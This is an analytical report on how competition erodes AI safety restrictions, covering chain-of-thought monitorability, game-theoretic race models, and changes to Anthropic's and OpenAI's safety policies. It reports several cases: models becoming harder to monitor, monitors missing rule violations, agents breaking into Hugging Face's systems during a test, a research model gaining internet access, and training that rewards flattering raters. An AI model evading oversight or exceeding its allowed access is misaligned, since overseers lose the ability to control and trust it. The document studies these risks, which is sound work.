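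In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI have since looked for the causes. They found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without it, and that some changes of architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In the March study, however, reinforcement learning reduced that control more than tenfold, so developers can't rely on it to either raise or lower control. Wang and colleagues describe both measures as imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow.

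Most of these causes are also things developers do to improve their models. Keeping the reasoning readable could therefore mean forgoing a better architecture or a stronger base model, which would be a much bigger sacrifice than the extra computation in the 2025 trade. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how big, because the safety overview doesn't estimate how much slower, more expensive or less capable Astra would be if it were as easy to monitor as Sol.

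A developer who means to protect the chain of thought from training pressure can still apply that pressure by mistake. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that the grading models had access to the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that this was unlikely to have done substantial damage.

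OpenAI still relies on monitoring, which it applies to every use of Astra in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 programming tasks. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which may well be true, but a model that is harder to monitor could also draw fewer flags because the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour.

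Readable reasoning does not always help the monitor, either. In an AISI test that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The number of records and the reason for the difference are unknown. Plausible explanations in the chain of thought may have led the monitor to overlook violations, or two models from the same family may share blind spots. The result conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 findings, and a developer that makes sacrifices to keep reasoning readable can't assume that oversight will improve.

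*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on, including whether the chain of thought still gives a monitor more information than the actions alone. These indicators would let customers and regulators see when a developer had made its models cheaper or more capable in ways that weakened oversight.

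The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying its design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

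## Models of developers racing under a safety cost

A developer that drops a burdensome safety restriction may overtake a rival that keeps it, but it also takes on more risk. Researchers study this tradeoff with mathematical models of AI races, in which each developer chooses how much to invest in safety. They use the models to work out how much each developer will invest if all of them act in their own interest.

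### The safety a lead can pay for

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

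Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can win only if its own safety is below s − Δ, so the best it can get by winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, capped at 1, which agrees with the paper's result. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain full safety if enmity is 0.3 or lower, but only a safety level of 0.3 if enmity is 1.

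| Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower gets 0.3 whether or not it undercuts the leader. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could get almost 0.5 by undercutting and only 0.4 otherwise.

When enmity is below 1, Δ/e is the safest of several possible outcomes. In the middle row, the leader's safety level could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. If the follower takes no precautions, the leader has to drop to 0.3 to stay ahead. But a follower that did this would be worse off winning than losing, so 0.6 is more plausible if teams choose carefully.

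The model's unit of capability is the amount a developer gives up for complete safety. If complete safety takes k units instead of one, the score becomes c − ks and the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(ke). Halving k then doubles the safety that a given lead can support, which is a strong argument for reducing the alignment tax. But the formula assumes that developers can choose any level of safety. If a restriction provides a safety level of 0.9 or nothing, a leader that can maintain only 0.3 will drop it entirely.

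### Information and the number of teams

In the general model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all choose s = μ/(en), up to 1. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses Δ/e as before. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

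| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous in this model because the gap in capability between the top two is smaller. With n teams the average gap is μ/(n + 1), so when μ = 2 it is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five. More teams do not add danger when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

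Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' positions in the race increases the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks than one that knows a rival is close behind. Public information can still be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low.

Later work largely reverses this result. In Armstrong's model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also consider races in which a small lead only improves the odds. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a lead is more decisive, and that the effect of revealing capabilities depends on the gap between rivals. Those who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that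 they are close have reason to compete harder. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) write in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that, on balance, revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A government that relied only on Armstrong's model might encourage secrecy when openness would be safer.

A weak, lagging state may also hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyzes states that can deploy a technology before learning to control its risks, found that if rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

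### What makes the race dangerous

Armstrong's bleak results depend on the prize going mostly to one team. The losing teams keep 1 − e, so e is lower in a market where several companies can sell AI contract reviewers, which lets each company choose more safety. The results also require safety to slow development. A restriction that improves the product by preventing reward hacking doesn't slow the leader or help a follower catch up. Teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't make their restraint conditional on what a rival does.

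Whether making safety easier reduces risk depends on how the model represents it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and others in which an alignment breakthrough can leave the world no safer. Suppose a company accepts a 10% risk of disaster, and a breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance. The company could keep its current system at a 5% risk, or build a more powerful system that brings the risk back to 10% and use the extra performance to beat its rivals.

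This response, known as risk compensation, can cancel the entire benefit of the breakthrough. In Armstrong's model, making safety easier reduces the speed a rival gains by cutting corners. In Trager's model, it also makes cutting corners less dangerous, so companies do more of it. If companies are already building the most powerful systems they can, they cannot respond this way, so any safety improvement reduces their risk. Small breakthroughs may therefore help most when companies care little about safety. The model even allows total risk to rise after a breakthrough, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

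### Who pays for computing power

Jensen and colleagues ask whether making compute more expensive would lead competitors to behave more safely. Each developer divides its compute between performance, P, and safety, S. Performance is p = B × P^β, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A × S^α / p^θ

The parameter θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful. A high θ means a large safety tax. A low or negative θ means a small tax or none, as might be the case for self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were safe.

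Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). If α = β = 0.5 and a system starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1), doubling both raises that chance to 91.5% when θ is 0.5 but lowers it to 88.3% when θ is 1.5, because the added power then creates more danger than the added safety work removes. More expensive compute therefore makes identical competitors safer only if θ > α/β, or θ > 1 in this example.

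A developer that receives a large enough subsidy can also win the race while still spending heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may reduce overall safety, because the rival spends less on safety to keep up. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often reduces overall safety, while subsidising a much more cautious one usually improves it when only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically at many settings but did not prove them.

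The total amount of money in the race also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence. Spreading the same resources over more firms leads them to favour speed, which raises the risk. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value and they may all prefer that nobody finish.

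### When restraint is stable

Restraint may benefit every team and still be hard to maintain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates the average payoff in Armstrong's model as expected safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. For two teams with μ = 2, e = 1 and public capabilities, the average payoff is about 0.29. If both teams could commit to complete safety before learning which one leads, each could expect 0.5.

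Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated responsible AI development as a collective action problem in a 2019 paper on cooperation between developers. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises it, all the companies invest less in safety than they would like and keep roughly the same relative positions. Askell and her co-authors argue that cooperation is easier when companies trust one another, gain a lot if they all cooperate, lose a lot if they all defect, gain little by defecting alone, and lose little by cooperating alone.

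*To regulate or not* (2019) models how safe and unsafe behaviour spreads among developers. Safe developers bear an extra cost and advance more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a personal setback. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) adapted this idea into a simple two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each round, a player advances one step by choosing Safe or one and a half by choosing Unsafe. If both choose Safe, each earns 1, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6.

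The race lasts nine rounds on average, and players don't know when it will end. The player who is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100, or the players split it if they are tied. The winner, or each tied player, may then lose everything, with a probability equal to a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. For players who never change their choice, these rules give the following expected payoffs.

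| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60%, Safe is better only if the player is at least 68% confident that the rival will also choose it. At 90%, 3% confidence is enough. So a high risk to the developer itself can make restraint stable even between rivals who hardly trust each other, but at intermediate risk the outcome depends on trust.

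Players can also vary their choices between rounds. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize but have a 10% chance of losing it. The expected payoff is 99, compared with 59 from mutual safety. A player who pledges to be safe no matter what therefore gives its rival an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. When Fernández Domingos and Han simulated how strategies spread through a population, the most successful one at that risk level began with Safe and then copied the rival's last move.

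Governments can change these payoffs. According to Jensen and colleagues, Han and colleagues later compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only taxes could lead to overregulation and suppress useful innovation.

### Restraint when everyone shares the danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability. Outside research sets a safe level of capability, which rises at a fraction g of the firms' maximum speed. Exceeding that level exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits, whichever firm is ahead. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

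The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of the risk from racing beyond the safe level. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms tied at the safe limit can't sustain permanent restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable, but always racing at full speed is not. Between these values, both are possible.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.3 whenever either firm exceeds the safe level. If safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so restraint fails. If it advances at nine-tenths of that speed, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint holds. Faster safety research helps because firms give up less growth by staying within the safe level.

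In the middle range, a firm can't bring about restraint just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.345 by racing too and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. But if each firm will hold back for as long as the other does, neither gains by racing.

This kind of restraint requires firms to notice a breach in time. When firms keep new models private before deploying them, a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and in the middle range a long enough delay can make restraint impossible. This is a serious problem for restrictions on how developers train, because rivals can't easily tell whether a company has stopped using myopic training, even though they can see when it releases a model.

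*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify such a race. It models the period between AI systems that automate programming for AI research and systems that surpass human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set each lab's share of compute for research to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

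Slowing down helps in this model because safety research gets more time before developers reach each level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same argument without a calibration. But existing systems are dangerous too, so slowing down also prolongs exposure to them, and Gan's result holds only if the gain in knowledge outweighs that added exposure.

Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because the other labs slow down only partly. Audits that set no limit on speed don't slow the race, since each lab still gains as much by hurrying. Even if every lab had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%.

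Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if this step comes before the labs take account of the danger they impose on each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. But these figures partly reflect Gan's assumptions. He assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, then sets the strength of competition to produce that choice. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition would lead the labs to behave as he assumes.

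Another of Gan's results makes unilateral restraint look less damaging to a lab's competitiveness. A lab that halves its research share arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of only about four months because its compute keeps growing in the meantime. A restriction that doubles the compute needed for research would cause the same delay. Whether a lab can accept that delay depends on how closely its rivals follow.

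### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play their race online. Participants often chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90%. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, participants did not behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and those who disliked risk did not choose Safe more often.

The rival's behaviour did predict unsafe choices. If a player had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were between 80% and 90% higher after the rival had chosen Unsafe. This fits models in which restraint depends on what others do. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and the pattern doesn't prove that the rival's choice caused the switch.

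The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe, the effect that gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe while the rival chose Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with less competition.

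In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on the same game, in races of two to five players. The models had no common strategy, and adding players had no consistent effect on how safely they played. Some models could recite the rules but made mistakes in tracking the race or calculating payoffs, and describing the same game differently could change their choices. Until models play more reliably, their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

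### Why tools may lose to agents

Race models usually reduce a restriction to a single cost. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent AI writer Gwern Branwen gave a more specific reason to expect restricted systems to lose. A tool AI only provides information for a person to use, while an agent acts on its own. Branwen argues that agents will be worth more because they don't have to wait for people, and will become more intelligent because they can learn from acting and choose what to study or compute next.

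Requiring human approval for each action can cause long delays. An agent that takes 50 actions of ten seconds each finishes a task in about eight minutes. If a person spends two minutes approving each action, the task takes about 108 minutes, and the company pays for 100 minutes of human work. Hubinger doubted for the same reason that microscope AI could compete.

The argument is weaker where mistakes can do serious harm. If a lawyer has to read a contract before anyone signs it, an agent that could sign it alone saves little. Companies can also have people approve only the few actions that are hard to reverse. Restricted training can still produce an agent rather than a tool. A system trained with MONA can act without waiting for a person, so it keeps the agent's advantage in speed. But Branwen's point about learning still applies, because myopic training is designed to leave out some of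 what the system could learn from the results of its actions.

### Customers, liability and dangerous tasks

Competition can also hurt unsafe developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a developer's unsafe methods and refuse its product. With the payoffs from the experiment, an unsafe developer earns 2.4 per round against a safe rival, compared with 1 if both are safe. Cutting corners therefore lowers its income only if the chance of discovery exceeds 58% per round, not counting the prize for winning. Discovery might be that likely if the product is a car that crashes often, but customers are unlikely to notice that an AI contract reviewer writes itself easy checklists.

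Liability can work even if customers notice nothing until a disaster happens. Suppose that in Armstrong's two-team race, a team that causes a disaster has to pay L. The leader can then afford safety of

(Δ(1 + L) + L) / (e + L)

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, a liability equal to the value of winning raises the affordable level from 0.3 to 0.8, because the follower now has much more to lose by undercutting. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took account of the losses a disaster causes to society.

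This works only if the developer expects to be able to pay, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and courts may not function after the worst disasters. The experiment also gives some reason for doubt, since raising the maximum private penalty from a 60% to a 90% chance of losing everything did not make people act more safely.

A developer can also reduce the tax itself by confining a restriction to dangerous tasks. If a fraction f of the work costs m times as much as usual, the average cost is multiplied by

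1 + f(m − 1)

If safety measures make 1% of tasks ten times as expensive, the average cost per task rises by only 9%. Making 0.1% of tasks a hundred times as expensive raises it by about 10%. Companies already limit the cost of overseeing employees in a similar way, by giving a few trusted employees access to the bank account and having everyone else send them requests.

The calculation assumes that dangerous tasks are no larger than others. If they make up 1% of tasks but 20% of the computation, making them ten times as expensive nearly triples the total cost. The developer also has to recognise them in advance. A cautious filter that flags 5% of tasks to catch the dangerous 1% would raise the average cost by 45%, and any dangerous task it missed would get no protection. Limiting restrictions to dangerous tasks works best for those that apply during use, such as separate readers, proofs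 or a smaller model that is easier to monitor. Myopic training affects everything a model does, so a developer would have to train a second model for the dangerous work.

Competition may also be strongest on the dangerous 1% of tasks. If these include the research that produces the next model, making that research ten times as expensive could lose the developer its lead, even though its customers would hardly notice the difference in price.

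## What developers have done under competition

Race models predict that when a rival is close behind, a developer will drop restrictions that make it less competitive. Testing this on factorisation, myopic training or formal verification would require a leading developer that had adopted one of them and then faced such a rival. As far as the public record shows, no frontier developer has ever committed to any of the three, so evidence about abandonment has to come from other safety commitments, such as promises to pause training.

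### Restrictions that nobody adopted

The companies' safety policies rely on other protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the conditions for releasing a model that could cause severe harm. To show that such a model won't cause harm on its own, OpenAI can argue that it can't act autonomously, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and AI monitors oversee it effectively, or that restricted permissions keep it from doing damage. None of these arguments requires OpenAI to limit how it trains the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on filters for dangerous requests, security against theft, monitoring, and tests of the model's behaviour.

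If a developer doesn't adopt a method, that is weak evidence of competitive pressure, because the developer may simply consider the method unnecessary for now, as MONA's researchers did. Stronger evidence would show that a developer thought a method worthwhile but rejected it because rivals wouldn't adopt it too. No leading company appears to have said this about any of the three restrictions.

Readable reasoning is a closer case. OpenAI valued it but still released Astra, which Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) describes as more capable because it does more of its thinking beyond human oversight.

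### The turn to outcome-based training

Since late 2024, developers have moved away from myopia. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its method for training R1. The method relied mainly on automatic checks of final answers, after DeepSeek had tried and failed to score individual steps. Other leading developers released reasoning models within months. This kind of training can reinforce a step in a model's reasoning because of a result that comes thousands of words later.

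OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than the previous approach needed, so it could release better models more often. A developer that refused to train this way would have risked falling behind in both model quality and release speed. Competition is therefore a plausible reason for the lack of interest in myopic training, though a developer without rivals would also have wanted these improvements.

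Developers then began using their models for longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the researchers worked. Running time isn't the same as useful work, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even so, a restriction that made agents worse at long tasks would now slow a developer's own research as well as reduce its sales.

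OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence on long tasks helps a model solve open problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. While a small group inside the company was using one such model, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, and withdrew access. It then built new tests, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. These remedies still let the model plan over long horizons, whereas myopic training would remove its incentive to do so.

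### From Ought to Elicit

Ought, which ran the trials with human volunteers described earlier, applied factorisation commercially. It built Elicit, an AI assistant that helps researchers find and analyse scientific papers, which became a separate company in 2023. Elicit divides a research task into a sequence of steps, guided by procedures such as the systematic review, in which researchers decide in advance how they will find, select and compare studies. Where dividing a task is a poor way to produce an answer, the company divides up the checking instead.

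Elicit repurposed factorisation more than it abandoned it. Ought had studied the method as a way to supervise systems that might become more capable than people. Elicit kept the small, checkable steps because they help it build a better product today.

Elicit argues that some safety measures are "alignment windfalls" rather than alignment taxes. A windfall is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise its profits within three to twelve months. The reputations of Elicit's users depend on what they publish, so they have little use for an answer that merely sounds plausible, and they have a reason to pay for a process they can check.

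If a checkable process lowers the chance of a serious error by q, and such an error costs the customer L, the process is worth up to q × L per answer. A customer whose contract reviews would otherwise contain a $100,000 error one time in fifty should be willing to pay up to $2,000 more per review to prevent it. For a student's summary, where an error might cost $20, the same improvement is worth 40 cents. The customer also has to know q, which is difficult when errors stay hidden for years.

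Training on human ratings is the best precedent for safety work that also pays off commercially. Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, estimated that it made up 5% to 20% of the total cost of the instruction-following version of GPT-3. The investment paid for itself because it made the model more useful. An early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress, behavior that would make a model hard to sell. Training on human ratings made models safer in ways customers could see, but it can also reward a model for flattering its raters, which customers might not notice.

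Start-ups may also miss windfalls, because they tend to plan only a month or two ahead and keep their discoveries secret. Supporters of the idea therefore want public research to look for more windfalls, and regulation to make unsafe methods less profitable.

Elicit benefits commercially from this argument, and its survival shows only that some customers will pay for its product. They might have chosen it for other reasons, or might switch to an unrestricted assistant that became accurate enough. Elicit also divides up work for language models that other companies train, so its success is weak evidence that those companies could restrict their training and stay competitive.

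### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements for a type of dangerous capability if a rival releases a model with such capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

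The clause rests on marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. If a criminal can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI achieves less by refusing. This reasoning works for misuse but not for a model that might cause a disaster on its own. If two companies each run a model with an independent 5% chance of disaster, the total risk is 9.75%, almost twice the risk from one, so a rival's carelessness gives OpenAI no reason to be careless too. The clause doesn't exempt safeguards against misaligned models, although its condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from lowering them.

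The requirement to stay safer than the rival limits how far standards can fall. If two companies both keep this promise, neither can drop its standards below the other's. But a company that hasn't made the promise can still lead the others to lower their standards to just above its own.

In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that the framework tracks. It now handles the risk by setting rules on model behaviour and political use and by investigating misuse. Fortune described this as a move from mandatory testing to a voluntary consideration. OpenAI didn't give competition as the reason in its list of changes.

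OpenAI does not invoke the clause in its main statements about the training pauses of August and September 2026. The clause is therefore evidence that the company wanted permission to respond to a less careful rival, but not that it has used that permission.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped a promise to pause. The first version, from September 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

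Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that the levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation, and the third was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND says that the highest level of security it describes, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

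Competition was an explicit part of Anthropic's argument. In its new policy, the company warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

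These reasons overlap, because the technical one depends partly on competition. A promise to pause until the company reaches an impossible standard amounts to a promise to stop. Anthropic could stop and wait for better security if it had no rivals, but because it has them, it would lose its place at the frontier.

Anthropic changed its policy to drop a potentially ruinous promise before the promise had caused any such loss. It acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and others overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It kept its existing safeguards, including filters introduced in May 2025 against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it could provide these filters at "reasonable costs".

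Earlier revisions are harder to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic changed the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it introduced the stronger safeguards, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the models' capabilities did not warrant that protection. Anthropic did not mention competition in either explanation, and outsiders can't tell whether pressure to release new models influenced the decisions.

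### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. The company's working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
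| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| One competitor introduces a better protection that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first commitment makes safety depend on the length of the lead, as in Armstrong's model. If leads last weeks, Anthropic has only weeks under this commitment to make a model safe.

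The second commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single careless or secretive competitor releases Anthropic from it. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence for each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting it for all four.

Neither promise to delay applies when the race is close and at least one rival is careless. Race models predict the most pressure to cut corners in this situation, and a pause by a single company might also achieve the least here. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

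Unlike unconditional promises, conditional ones give rivals a reason to behave well, as copying the rival's last move did in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations. But rivals have to believe the promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that AI companies' promises are worthless. If rivals agree, Anthropic's new promises will influence them less.

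Anthropic also added duties that don't depend on what other developers do. It has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, submit some reports to outside reviewers, and set public goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic grades itself on these goals, which it says are not hard commitments. A company can meet such duties without slowing down, so they hurt its competitive position much less than a pause would.

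### OpenAI's training pauses

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI paused some training. In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then restricted its training several times.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the service that runs code during training, then restored it with more restrictions |
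| After the incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | Confined Astra to more secure research environments, because it might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had held back |
| September | Paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access |
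| 1 October | Resumed training with internet access barred |

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch's index. This was long enough to matter in a close race, although the pauses covered only part of OpenAI's work.

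OpenAI has published no estimate of lost revenue. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing the company's research environments caused "great cost and delays", and estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity being monitored. If that overhead applied to all of a developer's compute, k in the earlier formula would be 1.2, and the delay would be about six weeks if compute grows fivefold a year or three and a half weeks if it grows fifteenfold. The real delay should be shorter, because much of a developer's compute goes to work that this system does not monitor.

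OpenAI's figures also show how a company can reduce the loss from a pause. In the week after 7 August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra and similar models fell by 59.2%. The amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decrease. If A is the amount that Astra-class models had before and B the amount that the others had, then

0.172B = 0.85 × 0.592A, so B ≈ 2.9A

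Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the total. Because use increased elsewhere, the net decrease was only about 2%. These figures cover one week and one kind of training, and they start after the sharp fall in July. But they show that restricting one model doesn't have to leave chips idle. Researchers moved to other work, which made the restriction less of a burden for OpenAI and also less effective at slowing AI research as a whole.

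### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's framework required some of this restraint. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some Astra work continue in secure environments and kept many other jobs paused. This met the requirement only if the new controls counted as adequate.

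OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, eleven days after saying it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. OpenAI kept the commitment in the sense that it slowed development, but it had to work out much of what the commitment required after the danger appeared.

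Unlike Anthropic in its February policy, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI would act unilaterally on safety standards for now, though the whole field would eventually have to coordinate on them. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can sometimes slow down alone.

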